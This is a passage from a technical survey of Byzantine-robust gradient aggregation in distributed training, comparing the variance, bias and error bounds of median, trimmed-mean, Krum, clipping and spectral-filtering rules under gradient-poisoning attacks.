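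The ordinary geometric median does worse when the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Magyar proves in *The efficiencies of the spatial median and spatial sign covariance matrix* that, for a broad family of bell-shaped distributions, this median is most efficient when the noise is equal in all directions, and calculates how the efficiency falls as the distribution becomes more elongated. The efficiency depends on how many directions carry a substantial share of the noise, so the number of parameters can mislead. If a model has a million parameters but all the gradient noise lies along one line, the geometric median acts as an ordinary one-dimensional median, with an efficiency of 64 percent. If the noise lies in a plane and is equally strong in both directions, the efficiency is 78.5 percent. Concentrated noise also hurts the rules that keep a compact group of gradients,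 because it makes distances unequal again, and those rules then do worse than choosing gradients at random.

Convergence proofs seldom show these differences in noise. *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (Wu, Ling and colleagues, 2019) bounds the mean squared error of the geometric median by a multiple of one worker's variance, σ². With no Byzantine workers and identically distributed data, the bound is 4σ². For 20 workers and evenly spread noise in many dimensions, the actual error is about σ²/20, eighty times smaller. Similarly, Yin and colleagues note that standard techniques could only show the coordinate-wise median to be as accurate as one honest machine, even without an attack. They needed a finer argument to prove that it benefits from averaging.

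### When trimming lowers the variance

For Gaussian noise, no unbiased rule has a lower variance than the plain mean. With heavy-tailed noise, where large errors are more common, trimming can lower the variance. The survey *Robust Estimation* describes a classic example by the statistician John Tukey, in which nine tenths of the values come from a standard Gaussian distribution and the rest come from one three times as wide. A server would receive similar noise if mini-batches occasionally contained very unusual samples.

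The variance of a single value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, so half of it comes from a tenth of the values. The plain mean of n values has variance 1.8/n. With 10 percent of the values deleted at each end, the trimmed-mean formula gives about 1.30/n, which is 28 percent lower. The survey puts the efficiency of the mean at about 70 percent of the best possible and ranks it below the median, but the formula for the median gives a variance of 1.80/n, nearly the same as the mean's. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, the median has half the variance of the mean.

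The amount of trimming often matters little once the tails are heavy. In a study of how to choose the trimming proportion from the data, Jurečková et al. find that the variance of the trimmed mean typically stays nearly constant over most possible proportions. A server that sets f̂ too high would then add little noise. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) shows that if the variance is finite, deleting a share of the sample that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows is enough to make large errors about as rare as they would be for Gaussian data. To tolerate a fixed proportion of Byzantine workers, however, a server has to delete at least that proportion at each end, however many workers it has.

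Any gain from trimming is also likely to be greatest with small mini-batches. A worker's gradient is an average over its mini-batch, and if single-sample gradients have finite variance, the noise in this average becomes more Gaussian as the batch grows.

### The batch size needed to undo the loss

If a worker's noise has variance v/b when its mini-batch holds b samples, the output of a rule with efficiency e has variance v/(enb). Multiplying b by 1/e reduces this to v/(nb), the variance of the plain mean with the original batches. The table gives the result for 20 honest workers, f̂ = 4, an original batch of 32, and Gaussian noise spread evenly over many parameters. It uses the large-sample formulas, which slightly overstate the median's loss with only 20 workers.

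| Rule | Variance relative to the plain mean | Batch size that undoes the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | about 1 | about 32 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.14 | 37 |
| Multi-Krum (m = 16), minimum-diameter averaging, FABA | 1.25 | 40 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.57 | 50 |
| m-Krum (m = 9) | 2.2 | 71 |
| Krum | 20 | 640 |

Each worker's computation grows by the same factor. A worker processes about 14 percent more samples per round with the trimmed mean and 20 times as many with Krum. Even then, Krum's gradient estimate is no more accurate than the plain mean of 20 small batches.

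For most of the rules, adding workers can also offset the added noise. If f̂ stays at 4, a rule that averages n − f̂ gradients needs 24 workers to average 20 gradients. If f̂ must remain a fifth of the number of workers, the rule needs 25. The coordinate-wise median needs about 31 workers to match the variance of the plain mean of 20. Extra workers barely help Krum in high dimension, because it still returns one gradient with variance of about σ². Reducing that variance requires a larger batch or another way to make each worker's gradient less noisy.

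## The bias that averaging survivors leaves behind

The variance comparisons so far assumed that all workers are honest and that their noise is symmetric. If either assumption fails, deletion can shift the expected output away from the true gradient, even when the honest workers draw from the same distribution. Skewed noise can cause this shift without any attacker, and Byzantine workers can cause it by sending values that look ordinary.

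### Skewed gradients

Suppose each worker's value in some coordinate follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that most values are small and a few are large. The distribution's median is ln 2, or about 0.69. With many workers, the coordinate-wise median therefore returns 0.69 although nobody has attacked. The trimmed mean is also too low, because the large values it deletes lie much further from 1 than the small ones. If it deletes a share β at each end, its output approaches

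1 − [β ln(1/β) − (1 − β) ln(1/(1 − β))] / (1 − 2β).

| Rule | Output with many honest workers | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1.00 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% deleted at each end | 0.83 | 0.029 |
| Trimmed mean, 20% deleted at each end | 0.76 | 0.057 |
| Median | 0.69 | 0.094 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging, FABA or mean around the median, 20% deleted in total | 0.60 | 0.162 |

The rules in the last row keep 80 percent of the values and still have the largest bias. The most compact 80 percent of an exponential distribution lies between 0 and 1.61, so these rules delete only the largest values. As with the skewed distribution described earlier, adding workers does not remove the bias. With 11 workers, the plain mean's squared error is already below the squared bias that the median approaches as workers are added.

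Averaging over a mini-batch reduces the skew. The median of an average of b exponential draws is roughly 1 − 1/(3b), so a mini-batch of 32 leaves a bias of about 0.01. A single worker's value has a standard deviation of 0.18, so the noise of the plain mean would match that bias with about 290 workers.

In a large model, deleting whole gradients can cause much less selection bias than the table suggests. Suppose a gradient has d independent exponential coordinates. A trimmed mean that deletes 20 percent of the values at each end is off by 0.24 in every coordinate, so its bias has length 0.24√d. FABA deletes the gradients farthest from the mean, and a large value in one coordinate barely changes that distance. Its bias per coordinate therefore shrinks as 1/√d, and the total length stays near 0.25 for any large d. This result depends on the coordinates being independent. If a rare kind of training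 example produces gradients that are large in many coordinates at once, FABA systematically deletes those gradients because they are the farthest from the mean.

Karimireddy and colleagues demonstrate this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, which they made imbalanced so that half the examples belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. All workers drew from the same distribution. Gradients from the same class resemble each other, so those from the two most common classes formed the compact majority. Models trained with the median, the geometric median or Krum learned only those two of the ten classes. They also prove that on some simple convex problems, these three rules fail to reach the optimum with any number of honest workers, while ordinary averaging reaches it. They consider the rules adequate for standard image recognition with large mini-batches, where the noise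 is nearly Gaussian, but advise caution with imbalanced datasets and language tasks.

### Attackers inside the honest range

Byzantine workers can create a similar imbalance deliberately. In the ten-worker example above, two attackers shifted several rules' outputs by sending a value that an honest worker had also sent. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small, consistent changes to many parameters have the same effect during training. In its experiments, 20 percent of the workers were enough to reduce a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50 percent. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must make large changes and know what the honest workers send. This attack needs only small changes, and when workers share a data distribution, attackers can estimate the spread of honest gradients from their own.

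Suppose the honest values for one coordinate are Gaussian, a fifth of the workers are Byzantine, and all of these send a value one standard deviation below the honest mean. The server trims a fifth of the values at each end. At the lower end, it first deletes the honest values below the attackers', which are about 12.7 percent of all values. It then deletes attackers' values making up another 7.3 percent, and the attackers' remaining 12.7 percent survive. At the upper end, the server deletes the highest quarter of the honest values. The average of the survivors is 0.31 standard deviations below the honest mean. About a third of this shift comes from the honest survivors, because the server trimmed more honest values from the top than from the bottom, and the rest comes from the attackers' values.

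The next table gives the shift for other rules when there are many workers, measured in standard deviations of the honest workers' values. It also gives the shift when the same attackers send an extremely low value instead.

| Rule | Attackers one standard deviation below the mean | Attackers extremely far below |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −0.20 | unlimited |
| Trimmed mean | −0.31 | −0.42 |
| Median | −0.32 | −0.32 |
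| Mean around the median | −0.39 | 0 |

The trimmed mean does worse against the obvious attack than against the hidden one. The server deletes all the attackers at the lower end, but it also deletes a quarter of the honest values, all from the upper end, and no honest values from the lower end to balance them. The mean around the median instead does worse against the hidden attack, as it did in the ten-worker example. All three robust rules do worse than the plain mean against the hidden attack.

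Rules that compare whole gradients have the same weakness. In a large model, an honest gradient with noise of standard deviation s in each of d coordinates lies about s√d from the honest mean. If the attackers all send the same copy of the honest mean with every coordinate shifted by slightly less than s, their gradients lie closer to the honest mean than the honest gradients do. With 20 workers, four of them Byzantine, FABA and Multi-Krum with m = 16 then keep all four attackers' gradients and discard four honest ones. The output shifts by a quarter of the attackers' shift, compared with a fifth for the plain mean. Krum selects an attacker's gradient, so its output shifts by the full amount.

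### Many small shifts add up

A shift that is small in each coordinate can be large overall, because squared distances add up across coordinates. If the output is off by c·s in each of d coordinates, then

‖bias‖² = d · c²s², so ‖bias‖ = c·s·√d.

For a million parameters with s = 0.001 and c = 0.31, the output is off by only 0.00031 in each coordinate, but the bias vector has length 0.31. The true gradient can easily be shorter than that late in training.

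The attack is well hidden only from rules based on single coordinates or total distances. Along the direction of the attackers' common shift, honest gradients vary by about s, while the attackers' gradients are about s√d away, which is a thousand times as far in this example. A rule that searched for directions in which some gradients stand out could find them. Gaucher and colleagues point out that other rules can achieve errors that do not depend on the dimension.

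A long bias vector can also reverse the direction of the update. The expected output is ∇L + bias, and its inner product with the true gradient satisfies

⟨∇L + bias, ∇L⟩ ≥ ‖∇L‖ · (‖∇L‖ − ‖bias‖).

The right side is positive only if the bias is shorter than the gradient. Otherwise, attackers who aim the bias against the gradient can make the server step uphill on average. *Fall of Empires* (2019) calls this inner-product manipulation and uses it to break the coordinate-wise median and Krum. The paper argues that earlier guarantees are inadequate because they only limit the distance between the output and the true gradient, and an output within that distance can still point the wrong way. The danger grows as training nears an optimum, because the true gradient shrinks while the mini-batch noise that conceals the attack does not.

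*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* describes both attacks with one formula. In both, all the Byzantine workers send an estimate of the honest mean plus the same small shift. The shift follows the noise in each coordinate in the first attack and opposes the gradient in the second.

### Why bias matters more over a long run

Karimireddy and colleagues stress that a shift too small to detect in one round can accumulate over many. Suppose the output in some coordinate has a constant bias of 0.31 standard deviations and random noise of about 0.3. If the model moves little over 100 rounds, the biases add up to 31 standard deviations, while the random errors typically add up to only about 3.

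To see what this does to training, suppose the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved. (Most papers write L for this constant, but L is the loss here.) Smoothness limits how much the loss can exceed its linear approximation:

L(θ − γR) ≤ L(θ) − γ⟨∇L(θ), R⟩ + (γ²M/2)‖R‖².

Write B for the bias of the output R and V for its variance, so that E[R] = ∇L + B and E‖R‖² = ‖∇L + B‖² + V. Taking expectations gives

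E[L(θ − γR)] ≤ L(θ) − γ⟨∇L, ∇L + B⟩ + (γ²M/2)(‖∇L + B‖² + V).

If the step size γ is at most 1/M, then γ²M/2 is at most γ/2 in front of ‖∇L + B‖². Expanding the square cancels the products of ∇L and B, which leaves

E[L(θ − γR)] ≤ L(θ) − (γ/2)‖∇L‖² + (γ/2)‖B‖² + (γ²M/2)V.

Each step therefore reduces the expected loss only if the squared gradient is larger than the squared bias plus γMV. Adding up this inequality over T rounds and dividing by γT/2 gives

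average of E‖∇L‖² ≤ 2Δ/(γT) + ‖B‖² + γMV,

where Δ is the difference between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss, and ‖B‖² and V are upper limits that hold in every round. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, prove a more general version in which the noise and bias can also grow with the gradient.

The first term falls as training continues, and the last falls with the step size, but the squared bias depends on neither. With γ = 0.01/M, Krum's twentyfold increase in variance, to σ², contributes only 0.01σ² to the bound. A hidden attack that shifts the trimmed mean by 0.31 standard deviations in every coordinate contributes 0.31²σ², or about 0.1σ², which is ten times as much. Reducing γ by a factor of ten also requires ten times as many rounds to keep the first term the same. A larger mini-batch does reduce the bias, because it reduces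 the noise that conceals the attack.

Ajalloeian and Stich also show that the bias term is tight. If B is the same in every round and there is no noise, the model stops moving where ∇L = −B, so the squared gradient norm there is exactly ‖B‖². How much the bias raises the loss depends on the curvature. If the loss is strongly convex, with curvature of at least μ in every direction, the excess loss is at most ‖B‖²/(2μ) once the other terms have vanished. Without strong convexity, the excess loss can be unbounded. In one of their examples, the loss has slope 1 everywhere to the right of a certain point and the bias is −2, so the server's estimate of the slope is −1 and the model keeps moving right. The squared gradient stays at 1, within the bound of 4, while the loss grows indefinitely.

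Karimireddy and colleagues prove that any method that ignores which worker sent which gradient from round to round has an error floor on some strongly convex problems. If a share δ of the workers is Byzantine, the expected excess loss on these problems is at least a constant times δσ²/μ, however long training lasts. The δσ² factor appears in a simple case where a share δ of the workers send σ/√δ and the rest send 0. If everyone is honest, the mean is √δ·σ. If the workers that send the large value are Byzantine, the honest mean is 0. The server receives the same numbers either way, so in one of the two cases its output is wrong by at least √δ·σ/2, and the squared error is at least δσ²/4.

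The result does not cover servers that keep track of each worker over time. In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) split the final error into a part that persists and a part that vanishes with more computation. Their lower bound on the persistent part is proportional to the differences between workers' data, so it is zero when all workers share one distribution. They also add variance reduction and acceleration to robust aggregation, and the resulting methods have no persistent error in that case. When workers share a distribution, the floor therefore comes from treating each round separately and can be avoided.

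### Error rates for the median and the trimmed mean

Yin and colleagues calculate how the error depends on the amount of data, the number of workers and the share of attackers. They write n for the number of samples each worker holds, m for the number of workers and α for the Byzantine share, and this subsection does the same. Each honest worker computes its gradient over all its n samples. For strongly convex losses, and leaving out constants, logarithms and the dimension, the distance between the trained parameters and the best possible ones is of order

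α/√n + 1/√(nm) + 1/n for the median, and

α/√n + 1/√(nm) for the trimmed mean, if it deletes a share of order α at each end.

The first term is the bias from attackers. A gradient averaged over n samples has a standard deviation of order 1/√n, and a share α of the workers can shift the output by about α times that. The second term is the ordinary sampling error of nm samples. Smaller steps do not reduce this error in this setting, because workers reuse the same samples in every round and so the error does not cancel across rounds.

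Attackers add more error than sampling does when α exceeds 1/√m. The crossover is at about 16 percent with 40 workers, 10 percent with 100, and 1 percent with 10,000. Adding workers reduces the sampling error but not the attackers' effect, so in a large system even a small Byzantine share can account for most of the error. Yin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on α/√n + 1/√(nm) in this setting.

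The median's extra term, 1/n, comes from skewness, as in the exponential example, where averaging b samples left a bias of 1/(3b). The term matters when many workers each hold little data. For 1,000 phones with 50 samples each, 1/n is 0.02 and the sampling error, 1/√(nm), is about 0.0045, so skewness could dominate even without attackers. For 40 workers with 1,500 samples each, 1/n is only a sixth of the sampling error.

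Skewness still biases the trimmed mean, even though its error rate has no 1/n term. If the server deletes a share β of the values at each end, skewness shifts the output by roughly β/n, and Yin and colleagues omit terms of that size from their rate because β/√n is larger. The trimmed mean also needs stronger assumptions than the median, whose proof requires only bounded variance and skewness. The trimmed mean's proof requires gradients whose tails fall off at least about as fast as an exponential distribution's, and the server must know an upper limit on α.

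Yin and colleagues' description of both rates as order-optimal leaves out the dimension d. In their full results, the attackers' term for the median is proportional to the length of the gradient noise, which typically grows as √d. For the trimmed mean, their bound grows in proportion to d. The corresponding term in their lower bound does not grow with d, and they acknowledge that the dependence on dimension may not be optimal.

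The error grows more slowly with dimension if only a few parameters matter. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (Wang, Zhang and Li, 2026) studies regression in which at most s of the d coefficients are nonzero, and uses a penalty that sets most of the others to zero. For the median, the attackers' term becomes α√(s/n) and the skewness term becomes √s/n. With 100 nonzero coefficients among a million, the dimension factor is 10 instead of 1,000. This requires the true model to be sparse, and the proof also needs a fairly accurate initial estimate.

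### Deleted honest values and surviving false ones

A lemma about the trimmed mean covers selection and hidden attackers in one calculation. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression*, prove it for a single coordinate, without assuming anything about the distribution of the honest values. In the usual notation of n workers, f of them Byzantine and at most f̂, the server deletes f̂ values at each end. Let t be the value it wants to estimate, and write each honest value as

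xᵢ = t + dᵢ + ξᵢ,

where dᵢ is a systematic offset of at most D and ξᵢ is a random error of at most U. Let V now stand for an upper limit on the absolute value of the average of the honest ξᵢ. Then

|trimmed mean − t| ≤ [(n − f)(D + V) + 3f̂(D + U)] / (n − 2f̂).

The proof keeps count of what the server deletes and what it keeps. Adding up the deviations from t gives

survivors = all honest values − deleted honest values + surviving Byzantine values.

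The deviations of the honest values add up to at most (n − f)(D + V). The server deletes 2f̂ values, so it deletes at most 2f̂ honest ones. At most f̂ Byzantine values survive, and these lie within the honest range. Each of these deleted honest and surviving Byzantine values, at most 3f̂ in all, is therefore within D + U of t. Dividing by the number of survivors, n − 2f̂, completes the proof.

When workers share one distribution, D can be zero. For n = 20 and f = f̂ = 4, the bound is then 1.33V + U. The average of 16 honest Gaussian values is typically off by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the most extreme of them is about two standard deviations from the mean, so the bound is about 2.3. The worst attack, where all four Byzantine workers send extremely low values, shifts the output by only 0.40 on average. The bound is loose because it is computed as if all twelve deleted or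 false values were as far away as possible and pushed the output in the same direction. It is also loose for the hidden attack on ten workers, where V is 0 and U is 0.4. The bound there is 0.4, while the trimmed mean was off by 0.1.

The lemma is more informative about how the error changes with the number of workers. If the Byzantine share stays fixed, V shrinks as workers join, but 3f̂U/(n − 2f̂) does not, because f̂ grows in proportion to n. Only more data per worker reduces U. This matches the α/√n term in Yin and colleagues' rates, where n is the number of samples per worker, and Wu and Shi draw the same conclusion for their own method. Without attackers, no false values can survive and the 3 becomes a 2, but the bound still allows for bias because the deleted honest values need not balance. Applying the lemma to every coordinate also makes the bound depend on the dimension again, since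 an error of up to e in each of d coordinates can have length e√d, or e√s if only s coordinates are nonzero.

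## Estimating the true gradient without deleting workers

A server can also use every gradient but limit how far each one moves the result. An honest worker with an unusual gradient then still influences the update somewhat. A Byzantine worker can influence it too, but only up to the limit.

### Medians as minimizers

The mean and the two kinds of median each minimize a total distance to the gradients. For a candidate output v, the server minimizes

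- Σ‖gᵢ − v‖² for the mean,
- Σ‖gᵢ − v‖ for the geometric median,
- Σ|gᵢⱼ − vⱼ|, separately in each coordinate j, for the coordinate-wise median.

Squaring the distances makes the mean vulnerable. As v moves, the squared distance to a gradient changes at a rate proportional to the distance itself, so a gradient a thousand times as far away pulls v a thousand times as hard. Without the square, every gradient pulls equally hard, however far away it is. The geometric median is normally the point at which these n equal pulls cancel.

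Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, use a lemma that limits how far this point can be from the true gradient. Suppose that a share of at least 1 − α of the gradients lies within a distance r of the true gradient, and that the geometric median lies at distance h from it. If v moves from the true gradient to the geometric median, its distance to each nearby gradient rises by at least h − 2r, and its distance to any other gradient falls by at most h. The total distance cannot rise, because the geometric median minimizes it, so (1 − α)(h − 2r) − αh ≤ 0, or

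h ≤ 2(1 − α)r / (1 − 2α).

With 4 Byzantine workers out of 20, the geometric median is at most 2.67r from the true gradient, and with 9 it is at most 11r away. If the noise has the same size in every coordinate, r and these bounds grow with the square root of the number of parameters. Without attackers, the geometric median's error is usually much smaller than the bounds, as its efficiency figures showed.

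### Averaging in groups before taking the median

Chen and colleagues apply the lemma to group averages instead of single gradients. The server divides the workers into k groups, averages the gradients within each group, and takes the geometric median of the k averages. With one group this is the plain mean, and with n groups it is the ordinary geometric median. A Byzantine worker can ruin its group's average, so more than half of the groups must contain only honest workers. Setting k slightly above 2f̂ is enough to guarantee this.

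Averaging gradients within groups reduces noise, but one Byzantine worker can corrupt its group's average and waste the honest members' gradients. Suppose the server puts 20 workers, four of them Byzantine, into ten pairs. The Byzantine workers can corrupt four pairs, which raises α from 0.2 to 0.4 and the factor in the lemma from 2.67 to 6. Pairing reduces r only by a factor of √2, so the bound rises from 2.67 to 4.2 times the original radius. If instead 2 of 100 workers are Byzantine and the server forms ten groups of ten, the bound falls from 2.04 to 0.84 times the original radius. Grouping also reduces the median's skew bias, as a larger mini-batch does.

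For strongly convex losses, Chen and colleagues prove that the trained parameters are within a distance of order √(df/N) of the best ones, where N is the total number of samples and d the number of parameters. Without Byzantine workers, the best possible rate is √(d/N). The server can achieve this rate with one group if it assumes f̂ = 0. If it assumes four attackers when there are none, it needs at least nine groups, and the error bound is about twice as large.

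They suspect that a better algorithm or analysis could remove the factor √f. Yin and colleagues' later rate partly supports this. Ignoring dimension, its attack term is √(f/N) multiplied by the square root of the fraction of workers that are Byzantine. When a fifth of the workers are Byzantine, the term is about 0.45 times √(f/N).

The geometric median has no closed-form solution, so the server approximates it, for example by repeatedly updating the inverse-distance weights. The approximation can add an error proportional to the length of the longest vector, which a Byzantine worker can make arbitrarily long. Chen and colleagues therefore have the server first remove any group average longer than a threshold, so the practical version of their method also deletes vectors.

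### Clipping around the previous update

In Karimireddy and colleagues' centred clipping, the server starts from a reference point v, usually the output of the previous round, and computes

v_new = v + (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖).

The server leaves a gradient unchanged if it is within distance τ of v. It moves a more distant gradient straight toward v until the distance is τ, so no worker can move the output by more than τ/n in one step. The server computes only the n distances to v, whereas Krum computes the distance between every pair of gradients.

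The server can repeat the step from the new v. Each step reduces a sum to which nearby gradients contribute according to their squared distance from v, and distant ones according to their unsquared distance. The result is the mean when τ is very large and approaches the geometric median as τ approaches zero.

In the ten-worker example, suppose the server starts from v = 1.0, which happens to be the honest average, and uses τ = 0.3. The honest values 0.6 and 1.4 count as 0.7 and 1.3, and the honest deviations from v still add up to zero. Whether both attackers send −10 (the crude attack) or 0.6 (the hidden attack), their values also count as 0.7, and the output is 1.0 − 0.6/10 = 0.94. Repeating the step moves the result towards 0.9, which is what the trimmed mean returned. Minimum-diameter averaging did better against the crude attack, returning exactly 1.0 because it deleted both attackers'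 values, but worse against the hidden attack, returning 0.825.

In the earlier exponential example, the noise is skewed and the true value is 1. With many honest workers and τ = 1, repeated clipping settles at 0.84. It lowers the largest 16 percent of the values, those above 1.84, to 1.84. Deleting those values and averaging the rest would give 0.65. Clipping is still biased, but less so, because it continues to count the outliers as large values.

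Karimireddy and colleagues prove a guarantee for Byzantine shares δ of up to 0.1. Let x̄ be the honest average, and let ρ² limit the expected squared distance between two honest gradients. After l steps from a starting point v₀, the output satisfies

E‖v_l − x̄‖² ≤ 3(9.7δ)ˡ · E‖v₀ − x̄‖² + 4000δρ².

At δ = 0.05, the first term roughly halves with each step. The second term is 200ρ², so the bound allows an error about 14 times the typical distance between two honest gradients. The paper does not try to optimize these constants. The more useful result is that the error vanishes when δ does. This requires the server to use a larger clipping radius when it expects fewer attackers, because clipping honest gradients can also cause an error.

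In their test on imbalanced MNIST with one image per mini-batch, the median, the geometric median and Krum stalled at 75 percent accuracy because they learned only two classes. Neither clipping nor the trimmed mean was limited to 75 percent, even though the trimmed mean deletes values. The test is therefore stronger evidence against rules that find the middle of the gradients than against deletion in general.

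On CIFAR-10, with 5 of 25 workers Byzantine, accuracy was stable for clipping radii from 0.1 to 1,000. A radius of 1,000 probably left most gradients unclipped, so this stability may be due as much to the attacks as to clipping. The hidden attack of Baruch and colleagues lowered accuracy considerably under every rule tested, including clipping, unless workers used momentum, which averages each worker's gradients over several rounds.

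### A clipping threshold that adapts

A server can also clip gradients before it applies another rule, such as the trimmed mean. In this version, it measures each gradient's length from zero and shortens any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, prove that no fixed C preserves (f, κ)-robustness. For example, if all workers send the same vector of length 2C, the spread is zero and a robust rule must return that vector, but the server has already halved it by clipping, so the output is wrong.

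Their method, Adaptive Robust Clipping or ARC, sets the threshold from the gradients themselves. The server sorts them by length, computes

k = 2f̂(n − f̂)/n, rounded down,

and shortens the k longest gradients to the length of the next one. With 20 workers and f̂ = 4, it shortens the six longest. Since k is at least f̂, the k + 1 longest gradients must include an honest one if there are no more than f̂ attackers. After clipping, no gradient is therefore longer than the longest honest gradient was. If everyone is honest, the server still shortens six honest gradients, but it keeps their directions.

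Adding ARC raises a rule's κ by at most 2f/(n − 2f), which is 0.67 in this example. No rule's κ can be below f/(n − 2f), so ARC at most triples it. This weakens the guarantee, but accuracy rose in the experiments. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with one Byzantine worker out of 17. A smaller α means more unequal data. Each figure is the highest accuracy reached during training under the worst of five attacks.

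| Rule | Data mix | Without clipping | With ARC | Plain mean, no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | α = 0.2 | 51.6% | 67.8% | 76.5% |
| Geometric median | α = 0.2 | 41.2% | 67.0% | 76.5% |
| Trimmed mean | α = 0.075 | 40.7% | 60.5% | 70% |
| Geometric median | α = 0.075 | 16.0% | 60.0% | 70% |

All the robust runs also averaged each gradient with its nearest neighbours before aggregation. Even with ARC, accuracy stayed about nine or ten points below that of the plain mean. Only the robust runs faced an attacker, so the gap includes both the damage from the attack and any loss of honest information.

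Fixed thresholds were unreliable in the same study. On MNIST with 15 workers and α = 0.1, C = 2 was the best of four thresholds when three workers were Byzantine, but its accuracy fell below 50 percent when four were. When the data were even more unequal, C = 20 did much better than C = 2.

Allouah and colleagues attribute ARC's advantage to its limit on the length of the output. If training starts from parameters where honest gradients are short, attackers cannot move the model far in the wrong direction in the early rounds. They prove an improvement only when the share of Byzantine workers is close to the largest that any method can tolerate. In an experiment, they multiplied the initial parameters by up to five. At a factor of five, accuracy on MNIST was about 10 percent with or without ARC.

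### The direction of greatest variance

Methods from high-dimensional statistics search for the direction along which a small, coordinated shift stands out. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Compute the mean of the gradients and their covariance matrix, and find the direction u along which they vary most.
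2. Measure how far each gradient lies from the mean along u.
3. Delete each gradient with a probability equal to its distance along u divided by the largest such distance. The furthest gradient always goes.
4. Repeat until the variance along the new u is below a threshold, or until 2δn passes are complete, where δ is the assumed Byzantine share.

Some versions give distant gradients less weight instead of deleting them. The server has to recompute the direction u in each pass because attackers can spread their gradients over several directions.

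The bias need not grow with the number of parameters, because a shift in the mean leaves a trace in the variance. To move the mean by a distance a, a share δ of the gradients must lie an average of about a/δ away in that direction. They then add roughly

δ · (a/δ)² = a²/δ

to the variance along it. If the variance of the remaining gradients is at most λ in every direction, the surviving attackers can shift the mean by no more than about √(δλ). The dimension does not appear in this limit.

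In the earlier attack, the model has a million parameters, honest noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 in each coordinate, and 4 of 20 workers shift every coordinate by 0.001, which gives a shift of length 1. Along the direction of the shift, the mean of all the gradients is 0.2 from the honest average and 0.8 from the attackers, so the variance is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Honest noise alone has a variance of only 0.000001 in that direction. The first pass deletes all four attackers. It also deletes each honest gradient with probability 0.2/0.8, or 25 percent, so the server loses an average of four of the sixteen honest gradients.

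The proof assumes that the honest gradients are stable, meaning that removing any small share of them does not move their mean very far or change their variance by much in any direction. Finite variance and a large enough number of workers make this likely. The assumption can fail if a rare class of training examples produces gradients that all point the same way, because these gradients then look much like those sent by attackers.

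"Large enough" is a demanding condition for a neural network. In the example, the errors of the sixteen honest gradients point in almost unrelated directions. Each error has a squared length of about 1, so the server measures a variance of about 1/20 along it. The variance along the attackers' direction is only three times as large, not 160,000 times. If the noise is spread evenly and d is much larger than n, the largest variance among the honest gradients is about s²d/n, where s is the standard deviation in one coordinate. A bias limit proportional to the square root of that variance still grows with √d, although it is smaller than s√d by a factor of √n. The guarantee is therefore independent of dimension only relative to the largest variance among the honest gradients.

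Lee and colleagues' algorithm, RandEigen, makes the procedure much faster. Earlier methods with this type of guarantee needed time proportional to at least nd², which is impractical for large models. RandEigen's running time is proportional to nd, apart from logarithmic factors. It first projects the gradients at random onto a number of dimensions proportional to log d, which approximately preserves the distances between them. It then finds the direction of greatest variance in this smaller space and deletes the corresponding full gradients.

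Their second change is to the stopping rule. The original threshold requires an estimate of the honest variance, and Lee and colleagues object that the server may have no clean samples to estimate it from. RandEigen instead stops when the largest variance hardly changes between passes, or when at most (1 − 5δ)n gradients remain. With 5 assumed attackers among 100 workers, it can therefore delete about 25 gradients before the second condition applies. At δ = 0.2, which they also tested, 1 − 5δ is zero, so the second condition does not limit how many gradients are deleted.

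The theoretical guarantee is loose. For δ up to 1/12, it bounds the expected bias by √20 · (2/δ + 2) times the square root of the largest honest variance. This factor is 116 at δ = 1/12 and about 900 at δ = 0.01, so the bound weakens as attackers become rarer.

The experiments are more encouraging. On MNIST with 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, an attack designed against this family of methods reduced accuracy to 9.8 percent with an earlier filter, while Lee and colleagues reached 93.4 percent with RandEigen. The earlier filter was vulnerable because it processed the parameters in blocks of 1,000 to save time and memory, which forfeits the dimension-free guarantee. Without attackers, RandEigen took about 2.5 seconds per round and the filter took 38.

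Without attackers, RandEigen matched the plain mean's accuracy of 94.5 percent on MNIST and 81.1 percent on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. When training a language model to classify the sentiment of sentences, RandEigen reached 92.5 percent and the plain mean reached 94.5 percent. Lee and colleagues attribute the losses to honest outliers that the filter deletes.

Deleting workers and estimating the gradient therefore overlap. RandEigen removes whole gradients, as FABA does, but selects them by their position along one direction instead of their total distance from the mean. Clipping keeps every worker but still discards part of an honest outlier's gradient. The accuracy of the update depends more on which honest gradients lose weight, and how much, than on whether the server keeps every worker.

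### A probability for each worker

The server can also let the weights depend on how likely each worker is to be honest. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) starts from a deletion rule that keeps the group of n − f̂ vectors with the smallest total squared distance to their own mean. The paper proves that this rule is (f, κ)-robust with κ = 4(1 + f/(n − 2f)), which is 5.33 when 4 of 20 workers are Byzantine. Like minimum-diameter averaging, the rule requires a search through all possible groups.

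To avoid the search, they replace each yes-or-no decision with a probability wᵢ that worker i is honest. The vectors they average are locally trained models, but the method works the same way for gradients. The server repeats three calculations:

- the output, R = Σwᵢgᵢ / Σwᵢ,
- the spread, s² = Σwᵢ‖gᵢ − R‖² / Σwᵢ,
- the new weights, wᵢ = 1 / (1 + δ̂/((1 − δ̂)pᵢ)).

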